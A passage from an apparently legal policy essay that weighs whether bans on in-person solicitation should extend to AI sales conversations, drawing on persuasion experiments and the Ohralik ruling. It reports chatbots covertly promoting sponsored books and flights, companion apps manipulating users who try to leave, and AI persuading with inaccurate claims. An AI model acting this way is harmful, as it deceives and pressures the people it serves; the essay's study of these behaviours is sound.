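*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) matched the conversation and the reading material more closely for length. The researchers recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not had the vaccine against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers, or who were unsure whether their children had. Some parents read about 600 words of government health material and others talked to GPT-4o, both for at least three minutes. The researchers had told GPT-4o each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and it wrote about 820 words in its usual style.

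The leaflet raised parents' willingness to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) compared with no message. The chatbot raised it by 0.48, which is practically the same. A more conversational version, which kept its replies to three sentences, wrote about 370 words and raised it by 0.33. After 45 days the leaflet still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot did. No group reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message.

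The chatbot could answer questions and had information about each parent's concerns, but it did no better than a leaflet. Public health agencies wrote the leaflet, which may have given it an advantage because some parents would trust them more than a chatbot. The trial therefore doesn't isolate the effect of live exchange, but it suggests that good writing can make up for the lack of it.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found no clear advantage for conversation. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom, either in a single message or in a six-turn conversation. Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 pp with either format. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 pp, so they should have detected an advantage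 as big as the one in Britain.

One chatbot used motivational interviewing, a counseling method that draws out a person's own reasons to change, and offered no arguments. It was often the least persuasive of all, and it had no reliable effect on immigration views. This suggests that interaction may not persuade people by itself.

Two smaller studies add little evidence. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had 200 Hebrew speakers discuss policy questions on the messaging app Telegram or read paragraphs about them. People changed 19.2% of their answers after chatting with a GPT-4 bot and 18.4% after reading paragraphs it had written. With 50 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, had a suitable design, giving people the same five facts in an essay, a chat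 or a text game. Those who chatted were more likely to say that the topic had become more important to them. But only 43 people took part, and the researchers relied on participants' own reports of how far their views had changed.

Political campaigns can also use video instead of chat. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with video in two experiments with 10,417 people. A chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute film of a teacher describing his undocumented students. Five weeks later, both effects had shrunk to a little over half their original size. In the second experiment, a chatbot running on the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

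The amount these chatbots wrote may explain some of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues told theirs to listen, build rapport and use simple language, and it typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation. The AI in the next set of experiments wrote that much in a single reply.

### AI against champion debaters

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) collected 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Each person talked with either an AI or a human, without being told which. Most conversations were about British policy questions, and those typically lasted 14 minutes.

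The researchers compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Ordinary recruits moved opinions by 4.7 pp, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. The best performers from an online persuasion tournament moved them by 7.2 pp, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 pp. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 pp more than they did. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

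Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, if at all. Forty-three of them came back, practiced against the AI that had beaten them, and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI was still more persuasive by 4.1 percentage points.

The gap closed when the researchers held one group of AI persuaders to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had taken a minute and a half to write about 54 words per reply, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, give or take 1.7, although its conversations ran to as many turns as before.

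The experiment does not show how a speed limit alone would affect a chatbot that could still write 300 words at a time, because the researchers restricted speed and length together. Even with both restrictions, the AI was still very persuasive, doing as well as coached champions. The experiments also show that AI persuades better than people do in a live chat, but not how much of its power comes from the chat being live, because no group read a written message instead.

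### Claims, accurate or not

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than people because it makes more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. When the researchers counted only accurate claims, the figure dropped to 75%.

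Participants were also bad at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims, just as they did from accurate ones.

The 89% figure describes averages for 13 groups, and nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Still, it fits the slowdown result and the earlier British experiments. In those experiments, telling one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts made it more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also told a different model to make things up, which did not make it more persuasive. False claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than a reason the models persuade people. If so, banning false claims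 would make an AI seller more honest without making it much less persuasive.

It is harder to decide whether 37 claims in 14 minutes count as information or as pressure. The later team suggests that long, instant replies may give people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. But they also point out that opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, and that the opinions changed by AI faded no faster than those changed by humans. The evidence is compatible with people learning something from AI, with people giving up on keeping track of its claims, and with both happening in the same conversation.

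### Donations, and what was left months later

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers as well as debaters. The canvassers had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers. On policy questions, AI was more persuasive than a group of 19 canvassers by 5.9 percentage points. Then 18 canvassers and an AI asked people to give money to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

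This result involves real money, so it is more useful here than another opinion survey. But the sums were tiny and came from a bonus people had only just received. The canvassers also had to type and could not paste in prepared text. The experiment shows that AI is better at fundraising by text message than people who normally do it aloud.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. People from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

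An effect that mostly disappears within a year is of limited use to a political campaign unless the vote is soon. This matters less to a seller, because the buyer only has to stay persuaded until she signs or until her right to cancel runs out. Similarly, the people who gave away their first £1 did not get it back when the effect wore off.

### Choosing a book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied something closer to a sale. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of about 5,500 titles, which the participants expected to receive. The researchers randomly designated one in five of the displayed books as sponsored. Since the sponsored books were on average no better than the others, uninfluenced participants should have picked one about 20% of the time.

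| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

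Each person was scored on the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, and the detection score is the average across people. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. When the chatbot was openly pushing sponsored books, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, though those who did usually knew which books it had favored.

Replacing a search page with a neutral chatbot only slightly increased the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and the increase could easily be due to chance. When the chatbot was told to sell, the share more than doubled. This effect is much larger than any in the political experiments, perhaps because few people have firm views about an unfamiliar novel.

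The study cannot show how much of that effect came from live conversation, because no group read a persuasive written advertisement. The neutral chatbot used the books' original descriptions. The selling chatbot praised the sponsored books, wrote about 67 more words on each of them than on the others, and mentioned the others' drawbacks. A printed catalog could do the same, but it could not adapt its praise to what a customer had just said she liked. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had cast doubt on the other books or described them in a flat, cursory way. Personalization was more weakly associated with their choices. This suggests that much of the effect did not depend on conversation, but the researchers let the AI choose its own tactics, so they could not test each one separately.

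Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. It may also show that people didn't care much, since most people in every group gave up the book they had just chosen for a dollar.

When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share of people who kept their books fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups with a selling chatbot, including the group that had seen labels all along. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept their books changed their minds. In the search group, the drop was only 1.2 points and could have been due to chance.

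Books are a low-stakes purchase, and these were free. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports a test in which people made decisions involving money after talking to a model explicitly told to manipulate them. In finance, the odds of the measured behavior were about one and a half times as high as in a comparison group without AI. The increases for public policy and health were smaller and could have been due to chance. Success at selling one kind of thing may therefore not predict success at selling another.

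### Labels, warnings and "I am an AI"

Online shops usually label paid promotion. In the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when there were no labels or warning, compared with 55.5% when there were both. Salvi and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance, but that doesn't prove the labels useless. With about 400 people in each group, the true fall could be as large as about 12 percentage points. The researchers also ran the labeled version a few weeks after the unlabeled one, with different people. The safest conclusion is that more than half of the people chose a sponsored book even after the researchers had told them what the chatbot was doing.

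The chatbot that tried to hide its purpose had a persuasion rate about 20 percentage points lower than the one that promoted openly, because it toned down its praise and treated the other books more fairly. It was still far more persuasive than the neutral chatbot, and hardly anyone could identify the books it was promoting.

Another kind of disclosure tells people that they are talking to a machine, as Florida's bar requires of law firm chatbots. Chen and colleagues tested this by having the same chatbot introduce itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others. This made no difference to how much people's opinions changed, either immediately or after five weeks. Someone deciding whether to trust legal advice might care more about who is giving it than someone discussing college tuition for immigrants. But the result gives little reason to think that this disclosure protects people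 against persuasion, though it may still be valuable as a matter of honesty.

### Talking aloud

The experiments described so far all used typed chat, while solicitation bans mainly cover visits and telephone calls. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, compared typed and spoken AI. They assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, to no conversation, or to one of four talking characters on a screen. The characters were a beluga whale, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actress Emma Watson, and an unnamed ordinary woman. After at least five minutes of conversation about the environment, people chose between products in a simulated shop.

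People who had talked with any of the four characters chose more environmentally friendly products than people who had used the text chatbot. The difference between the characters and no conversation was almost exactly as large, so the chatbot seems to have had practically no effect on these choices.

That is a reason to be careful about applying the results of typed experiments to AI telephone calls, but it does not yet show that voice makes the difference. The characters had faces as well as voices, and people spoke to them instead of typing, so any of these could be responsible. Nobody bought anything, and no character was trying to earn a commission. An experiment on AI telephone sales would need to offer the same product on the same terms by voice, by chat and in writing.

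### Saying goodbye to a companion

Someone who dislikes a sales chat can close the window. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user politely tries to end a conversation. These apps offer AI characters as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. In 200 conversations per app, the user said goodbye after four exchanges and the researchers recorded the reply.

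In five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. In some replies, the character said the user was leaving too soon, complained of neglect, or hinted at something the user would miss. In others, it acted out physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used emotional manipulation.

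The paper describes these as real farewells, but GPT-4o wrote the users' side of the conversations. The replies came from real apps, so the test is good evidence of how the apps behaved at the time. It doesn't show how often the apps behave this way with people who have used them for months.

In a test of these tactics, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They stayed another 16 seconds on average if the chatbot simply wished them well, 98 seconds if it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, 63 seconds if it pretended to grab them by the arm, and 42 seconds if it begged them not to leave. The analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity when the chatbot had one more thing to tell them and, in general, out of anger, which led them to write back and object. They did not appear to stay because they were enjoying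 themselves.

The researchers read 250 conversations in which the person sent at least one more message after the chatbot tried to keep them from leaving. In about three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were courteous to the chatbot. When one chatbot asked a participant whether it mattered to him at all, he assured it, "You have been more than enough."

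The Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers had argued that people can ignore a chat message without feeling rude. These conversations suggest that this becomes less true after someone has spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot. However, the delays in leaving were short, and participants had a large button for ending the conversation. The chatbot also did not ask for money, so the experiment does not show that people who stay an extra minute and a half are more likely to buy.

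These tactics are also risky for companies. In another of the team's experiments, people who read manipulative farewells were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others, especially when the language was coercive or needy. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer the hint about one more thing, which kept people longest.

People do walk away from a chatbot with an agenda when they have no attachment to it. In the vaccination trial by Sehgal and colleagues, 39 of the 324 parents assigned to the usual chatbot started the session but never reached the question about their intentions. So did 33 of the 324 assigned to the chattier one, but only 9 of the 325 assigned to the leaflet. Technical problems may account for some of these departures, but many of the parents seem to have chosen to leave.

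### Refusing a machine

Some people may find it easier to refuse a machine than a person, because a machine has no feelings to hurt or commission to lose. None of these experiments tests this directly. A good test would have a machine and a human make the same request, tell people which one they were dealing with, and compare how often they refused.

The most relevant results are mixed. Havin and Kleinman told people in advance whether their partner was a bot or a human, and opinions changed about equally often with each. But their participants were discussing policy and had no request to refuse. Participants in the donation experiment did have a request to refuse, and they gave more to the AI, but they did not know it was an AI. The courteous goodbyes suggest that many people feel some obligation to a machine, at least when it behaves like a friend. These results do not show whether Wanda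 Lou Holbert would have found it easier to turn down an AI on her phone than a lawyer in her living room.

### People and models the experiments missed

Nearly all participants were people who take online surveys for money. They had agreed to take part and knew they were in a study. The largest experiments tested whether AI worked especially well or badly on particular groups. AI was clearly more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 groups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined. Its lead was somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 pp) than among those who knew more (5.4 pp).

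These experiments provide useful evidence about the general public, but none of them singled out people who had just been bereaved, injured or arrested, or compared lonely people with others. An ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers send a sales bot to someone days after a car crash, so evidence about people in distress will probably have to come from complaints, cancellations and companies' transcripts.

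Paying people to take part also hides one of the main obstacles to persuasion, getting anyone to listen. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they thought campaigns could not easily use chatbots on a large scale, because most voters do not want to discuss politics with one. A company whose assistant people already use for shopping or advice does not have this problem.

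The models have changed as well. Most of the experiments that found no advantage for conversation used GPT-4, GPT-4o or versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025. The book experiment used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the canvassers who raised money for charity competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have since released stronger models, but a stronger model is not always more persuasive. In the British experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training had persuasive effects 3.5 percentage points apart. The researchers estimate that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add slightly less than that. A regulator will therefore have to test a particular sales chatbot to know how persuasive it is, and test it again after an update.

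## Which reasons for the ban carry over to AI

Justice Powell's seven reasons in *Ohralik* concerned a lawyer at a bedside, and only some of them fit any given AI conversation. Which ones fit depends on how the conversation starts and what the person wants from it. Suppose a woman is recovering from a car crash, and a finance company would like to lend her money, at a high interest rate, against the compensation she expects. An AI might sell her the loan in three settings:

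- She goes to the lender's website and opens a typed chat.
- An AI voice system telephones her for the lender, although she has not asked for a call.
- An AI companion or assistant that she has talked to every day for a year starts recommending the loan, because the lender pays its maker.

### Time to answer and time to think

Powell's first reason was that live solicitation demands an immediate answer. This applies well to a telephone call, where the caller is waiting for a reply, but poorly to a typed chat, where the user can leave a message unanswered while making dinner.

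But AI does remove the small, unplanned protection that human slowness has always given buyers. In the British experiments, people could think while a champion debater typed, but the AI's replies appeared at once.

The second reason was that the person solicited has no time to compare or reflect. One objection to applying this reason to chat is that people can reread typed text. Someone offered a loan in a chat can scroll back to the interest rate, work out what she would owe and send the page to her brother. Wanda Lou Holbert could do none of this with what Ohralik told her in her living room. This is a real advantage of text, but it helps only if she rereads the terms before she is bound by them.

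Software can now shorten that interval to almost nothing. *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a Stanford HAI policy brief on AI agents, describes agents that "execute purchases using stored payment details". Ohralik brought Carol McClintock a contract two days after she told him to go ahead. An assistant with access to her accounts could have completed the deal before she hung up.

Instant purchase is more worrying after an hour of persuasion, because the buyer commits while the seller's arguments are fresh and she has heard no others. Online shops with one-click ordering have long let people buy without a pause, but they are not usually compared to a lawyer soliciting a patient at a hospital bed.

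The companion doesn't need to hurry her. It can mention the loan on Monday, drop the subject, and return to it on Thursday when she says the rent is due. She has plenty of time to reflect, but she may do much of it by talking to the companion.

### Hearing the other side

Powell's third reason was that the person hears one side of the case and nobody is present to answer it. Exactly the same is true of the AI call. In the typed chat she is also alone with the seller, but she can look up the other side online in another tab.

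She could also ask a second AI, which could explain the loan's true cost in seconds, for free and at any hour, as no bar association could have done for Wanda Lou. This is probably the best objection to the analogy, and there is some evidence for it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which operators gently nudged chat assistants to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the 23 models complied. The new study tested twelve models for a request that ordinary users could type to escape the nudge. The best request cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero for two OpenAI models. So she may not need a second AI, because the sponsored one may give her a fair comparison if she asks the right way.

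She has to think of asking for a second opinion, though, and someone who notices no bias has no reason to. Most people in the book-buying experiment noticed none. The operators in the flight study only nudged their models, and a lender could give firmer instructions. A second AI may also have its own sponsors.

This remedy is weakest for the companion. If she has spent a year asking it what to do about her sister, her job and her back pain, she will also ask it for a second opinion on the loan.

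### An expert manner and a person in trouble

The fourth reason for the ban was that a professional persuader was dealing with a distressed layperson. Louis Rosenberg, a technologist who worked on early virtual and augmented reality, has made the best-known argument that AI will be more persuasive than human professionals. Rosenberg (2023) describes an "AI manipulation problem", in which conversational agents pursue a sponsor's agenda through "real-time adaptive influence", adjusting their tactics as the person responds. In VentureBeat's *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, he says human salespeople also chat with customers to assess them and find "the buttons they can press", but he expects AI to be far better at it. His essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs are not Jobsian bicycles of the mind* extends the worry to wearable devices, which could monitor a person's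 reactions all day and use each one to choose the next message.

Rosenberg was right about the strength of AI persuasion, at least in text, where AI has beaten debating champions and professional fundraisers. The evidence for his explanation is weaker. When Hackenburg and colleagues made their AI write as slowly and briefly as a human, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening, and they did no better than those who relied on facts. These results seem to fit persuasion through well-prepared arguments and information better than persuasion through finding what moves a particular person.

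The fundraising experiment offers Rosenberg more support. People rated the AI above the canvassers for drawing them into commitments step by step and getting them to plan what they would do. But they also rated it higher on everything else the researchers asked about, so the ratings may only reflect that it had convinced them. Nobody in these experiments wore a device or spoke aloud, so Rosenberg's main prediction remains untested.

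Rosenberg's remedy is also very broad. In *Worried About AI?*, he calls on regulators to ban AI systems from using people's real-time feedback, including their verbal and emotional reactions, to persuade them. An AI seller that could not use a customer's verbal reactions could hardly answer her doubts about the interest rate. The proposal makes more sense if it covers only signs of emotion, such as a shaking voice.

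An expert manner can persuade people on its own. Justice O'Connor argued in *Edenfield* that expertise lets a professional overawe a client, and a chatbot that talks fluently about loans, injuries and court procedure gives the same impression of expertise without a license. Salvi and colleagues worry that shoppers will see such a system as impartial and authoritative, but their results give that worry limited support. People who shopped with a chatbot enjoyed it more than people who used a search page, but were no more confident they had picked the right book.

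Distress varies more by setting than expertise does. Many people who open a lender's chat are just comparing rates. A lender that phones people from a list of recent crashes has selected them for their misfortune, as Ohralik did. Companion chatbots attract many people in trouble without selecting them. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), about half of American adults use chatbots, and many users say they use them for emotional or mental health support. An article from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) points out that a chatbot could draw on hundreds of earlier conversations about a person's relationships, health and money. Ohralik had to visit Carol's parents to learn what was in their insurance policy.

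### Who wanted this conversation

Powell's fifth reason was that the person did not seek the approach and cannot easily avoid it. The usual answer for chatbots is that the user starts the chat and can close it. This answer works for the lender's website, because she went there to ask about a loan at a time she chose and could have talked to her brother first. Footnote 24 of *Ohralik* describes almost the same situation. The answer fails for the AI call, although she can hang up, as the executives Scott Fane cold-called could.

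The companion case is harder to classify because the user did start the conversation, but she started it a year ago and wanted company. She has not chosen a lender or a time to talk about borrowing. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots give users an illusion of high agency, and typing every prompt does make it easy to feel in charge of where a conversation goes. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, starts from the opposite view in *Same old playbook, new target*, which treats prompting a chatbot as the user's own act of communication. That is a good reason not to interfere with what she asks, but a question about how to sleep with a sore back is not a request for a loan offer.

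In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026), the law professor Mauricio Figueroa makes the fullest argument about AI companions that sell. He says that people talk to companions to be understood or reassured, so they do not listen for a sales pitch. He would prohibit undisclosed promotion in such conversations. One of his examples comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who tried the companion app Replika in friendship mode. Within three minutes and sixteen messages, it told her "I miss you" and offered to send a selfie. It then showed her a blurred, suggestive picture that she could see clearly only if she paid for a subscription.

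Boine could at least tell that the app was selling something. Figueroa is more worried about offers that people would not recognize as sales pitches, such as a meditation app recommended to someone who mentions stress, or keepsakes suggested to a widow by a chatbot that imitates her husband. He presents these as possibilities and does not show that they are common. They would fit Powell's fifth reason better than the Replika offer does, because people cannot avoid a pitch they do not recognize.

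Even if an AI companion is more like a friend than a stranger, as its company might argue, the reason for exempting friends from the ban doesn't apply if the company cultivates the friendship to earn money. Ohio's rules let lawyers take work from close friends and relatives after giving them unsolicited advice, and the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ohralik* that such approaches were unlikely to cause the same problems. Presumably a friend cares about more than the fee and has to face the client afterwards. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that AI companies often depend on engagement and design companions to create attachment and emotional dependence, using flattery and a human persona.

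Refusing an AI is also supposed to be easier because it doesn't hurt the AI's feelings or cost it a commission. This is plausible for cold calls, though untested. There is more reason for doubt with companions, since people in the goodbye experiment were often polite to a chatbot they had talked to for only fifteen minutes. Figueroa retells an older example, the story of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that asked open-ended questions. The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, knew it was a program but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Wanting privacy with a machine is different from being unable to refuse it, but the story suggests that people won't always treat a machine like one even when they know what it is.

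### A transcript that the company keeps

Powell's sixth reason was that in-person solicitation often has no witness or record, and this supported his best argument for a preventive rule. If a state can rarely prove what a lawyer said at a bedside, it has grounds to forbid the visit. An AI conversation can leave a complete transcript, so a state could punish only the sellers who lie or threaten.

The company holds the transcript and may delete it, or produce it only when doing so helps the company, much as Ohralik did with his hidden recorder. A legislature can largely solve this problem by requiring companies to keep records and hand them over, which it could not have done for conversations that nobody recorded.

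Transcripts that could help a regulator catch a bad conversation can also help the seller make later ones more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute does not let its researchers share most transcripts from the persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the transcripts often contain personal data, and that anyone who had both the transcripts and the measured results could train a more persuasive model. A company that stores its sales chats with its sales figures has the same kind of material. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Persuasion Pipeline*, a report on marketing to young people, warns of "continuous optimization of persuasion itself".

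Inspecting a companion's transcripts would also raise a privacy problem. Figueroa notes that a company can reasonably monitor a hotel booking chat for accuracy, but that people expect something quite different when they confide in a companion. To find the loan offer, an inspector might have to read a year of her private conversations.

### A sponsor she cannot see

Powell's last reason was that the speaker has a financial interest in the answer. Every seller has one, so this does little to distinguish a dangerous conversation from an ordinary one. A customer on the lender's own website knows who profits, and an honest AI caller will tell her.

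A user may not know that the companion has a financial interest, which makes that interest more dangerous than it was in *Ohralik*, where the lawyer asked openly for a third of the money. A hospital administrator mentioned in a footnote to the opinion is a closer match. Carol told Ohralik that the administrator was urging her to hire another lawyer. The opinion does not say whether anyone was paying the administrator, and Carol probably had no way to find out. Powell wrote in another footnote that a lawyer's agents would present problems similar to those presented by the lawyer himself, so his reasoning already extends to paid intermediaries.

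An assistant may also know things about a borrower that a lender would pay for. The Stanford brief describes agents that compare prices with what they have learned about a user's willingness to pay. An agent working for the borrower can use this knowledge to reject bad offers, but if the lender is paying, the lender could use it to work out how much interest she will tolerate.

### The results side by side

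| Powell's reason | Typed chat she opened | AI call she did not seek | Companion that starts to sell | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Immediate answer | Weak | Strong | Weak | A caller waits for a reply, but she can leave typed messages for days. |
| 2. No time to compare or reflect | Partial | Strong | Partial | She can reread text, unless the system completes the purchase first. |
| 3. One side of the case | Partial | Strong | Strong | Other advice is a tab away from the chat, but she may ask the companion itself. |
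| 4. Expert persuader, distressed layperson | Depends on her | Strong | Strong | The lender calls people because they are injured, and the companion knows her troubles. |
| 5. Unsought and hard to avoid | Weak | Partial | Strong | She can hang up on a caller, but may not recognize a companion's pitch. |
| 6. No witness or record | Partial | Partial | Partial | Records can exist, but the company controls them. |
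| 7. Financial interest | Present but obvious | Present but obvious | Strong | She may not know that the lender is paying for the advice. |

The AI phone call comes closest to Ohralik's visit. A state that bans people from making a particular sales call has little reason to let a machine make it. But AI's measured advantage over people may be smallest on the telephone. In text, that advantage disappeared when researchers limited AI to human length and speed, and no caller can usefully speak as fast as an AI can write. An AI caller might therefore be about as persuasive as a very good human caller. That level of persuasiveness was enough to worry Powell, and a lender could run thousands of AI callers at once.

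The companion scores highly for different reasons. It can influence her without rushing her, because she trusts it and the payment is hidden. This is closer to the abuse of a confidential relationship in undue influence law than to a stranger soliciting at a hospital bed, so a rule that addressed only haste would not cover it.

The case for a ban is weakest for the chat she opened, which is also the most common kind of AI sales conversation that lawyers' conduct rules have dealt with. Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots deserve weaker speech protection because they respond to individual users and are not public squares. That reasoning applies equally to all three settings, so a legislator cannot use it to decide which of them resembles the hospital room.

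### When persuasion consists of information

Even where the comparison with *Ohralik* is close, a serious objection is that AI seems to persuade mainly by telling people more things. The Supreme Court protected lawyers' advertising in *Bates* because information helps people decide, whereas Powell worried in *Ohralik* about pressure. If the woman borrows money because a chatbot explained the loan better than a leaflet could, the chatbot has done what the Court in *Bates* hoped advertising would do.

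The same method can produce results that most people would welcome. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, the psychology and marketing professor David Rand discusses research in which chatbots lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by going through the evidence with them (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand 2026). Anyone proposing a rule against persuasive AI would have to explain why this is acceptable and a well-argued sales chat is not.

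Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, makes the strongest case for access to AI advice. In *AI + 1A* (2026), he attacks a New York bill that would stop chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that could amount to practicing a licensed profession. He argues that the bill would hurt the poorest people most, because they may have no other access to legal or medical advice. Justice Marshall made much the same complaint about the solicitation ban. Barthold also rejects persuasive power as a reason for regulation, writing, "We protect speech precisely because it is powerful". Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. Neither argument is mainly about sales, but both would apply to a chatbot that explains a loan to someone who asks.

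One answer is that the information may be wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. If false claims work about as well as true ones, changing someone's mind in a conversation is no evidence of having informed them. This answer justifies rules against false claims, but not much more. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A lender with an accurate chatbot could fairly say that this concern doesn't apply to it.

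The other answer is that long, instant replies may leave people too little time to think of counterarguments, which would be Powell's second reason applied to typed conversation. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited, and it counts somewhat against the idea that AI's effects faded no faster than those of human persuaders.

The experiments do not establish why a large number of claims persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possibilities. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If either of the first two explanations is right, people are responding to what the claims say, which is what the Court wanted in *Bates*. If the third is right, the number of claims has overawed them, and O'Connor's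 worry about expertise applies.

The woman might say afterwards that she is happy with the loan, just as most people in the book experiment who had kept their sponsored book still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship. Sylvie Delacroix of King's College London thinks this kind of approval is not enough to settle the matter. In her abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Delacroix on Conversational AI and Receptivity to Emergent Salience* (2026), she argues that something can have gone wrong even when manipulated people endorse who they have become. They may have lost some of their ability to notice that a thing matters when none of their habits point to it. After a year with a companion that turns every worry into a money problem, for example, the woman might never think of asking her brother for help, and might be quite content with the loan. This describes well what a companion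 could do slowly, but it would be very hard to apply in court, because a contented customer who has been manipulated looks just like one who made a good choice.

The information objection is much weaker against a rule that doesn't restrict the information itself. Ohio's rules let Ohralik give advice and only stopped him from using it "as bait" to win a fee. Few lawyers would give advice that they couldn't use to win a fee, but an explanation from a chatbot costs its provider very little. Barthold himself would accept a law against deceiving people into relying on a chatbot, such as by telling them that they don't need to see a doctor. A similar law for loans could let a chatbot answer a borrower's questions all night but stop it from falsely telling her that she doesn't need to ask anyone else.

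## How to measure undue pressure in an AI conversation

A single customer can rarely show that a chatbot pressured her, but researchers can learn more from groups. If researchers change one feature of a sales conversation for a randomly chosen half of the customers, and the two halves buy different amounts, that feature probably caused the difference.

Which features to change depends on what counts as pressure. Undue pressure can be defined as influence that leads a person to a decision they would not make if they had time to reflect, a chance to compare options and an easy way to leave. This definition does not depend on the size of the effect. A chatbot might double sales of smoke alarms without pressuring anyone, by explaining how fast a house fire spreads, while another might raise sales of a bad loan by only 2%, entirely by wearing down people who are too tired to argue.

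Under this definition, a sale is suspect if the buyer would not have bought with something she lacked, such as more time, a chance to compare options, or a way to leave. Researchers can give buyers each of these and see whether they still buy. They can also test whether the live exchange or a hidden payment affects the result, and record which buyers give in.

| Test | What researchers compare | Result that suggests pressure |
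|---|---|---|
| Live or written | The same claims in a chat and on a page | The chat sells more |
| Delay | Deciding now and deciding a day later | The chat's extra sales vanish overnight |
| Avoidance | Offers with and without a way to opt out beforehand | People opt out and sales fall |
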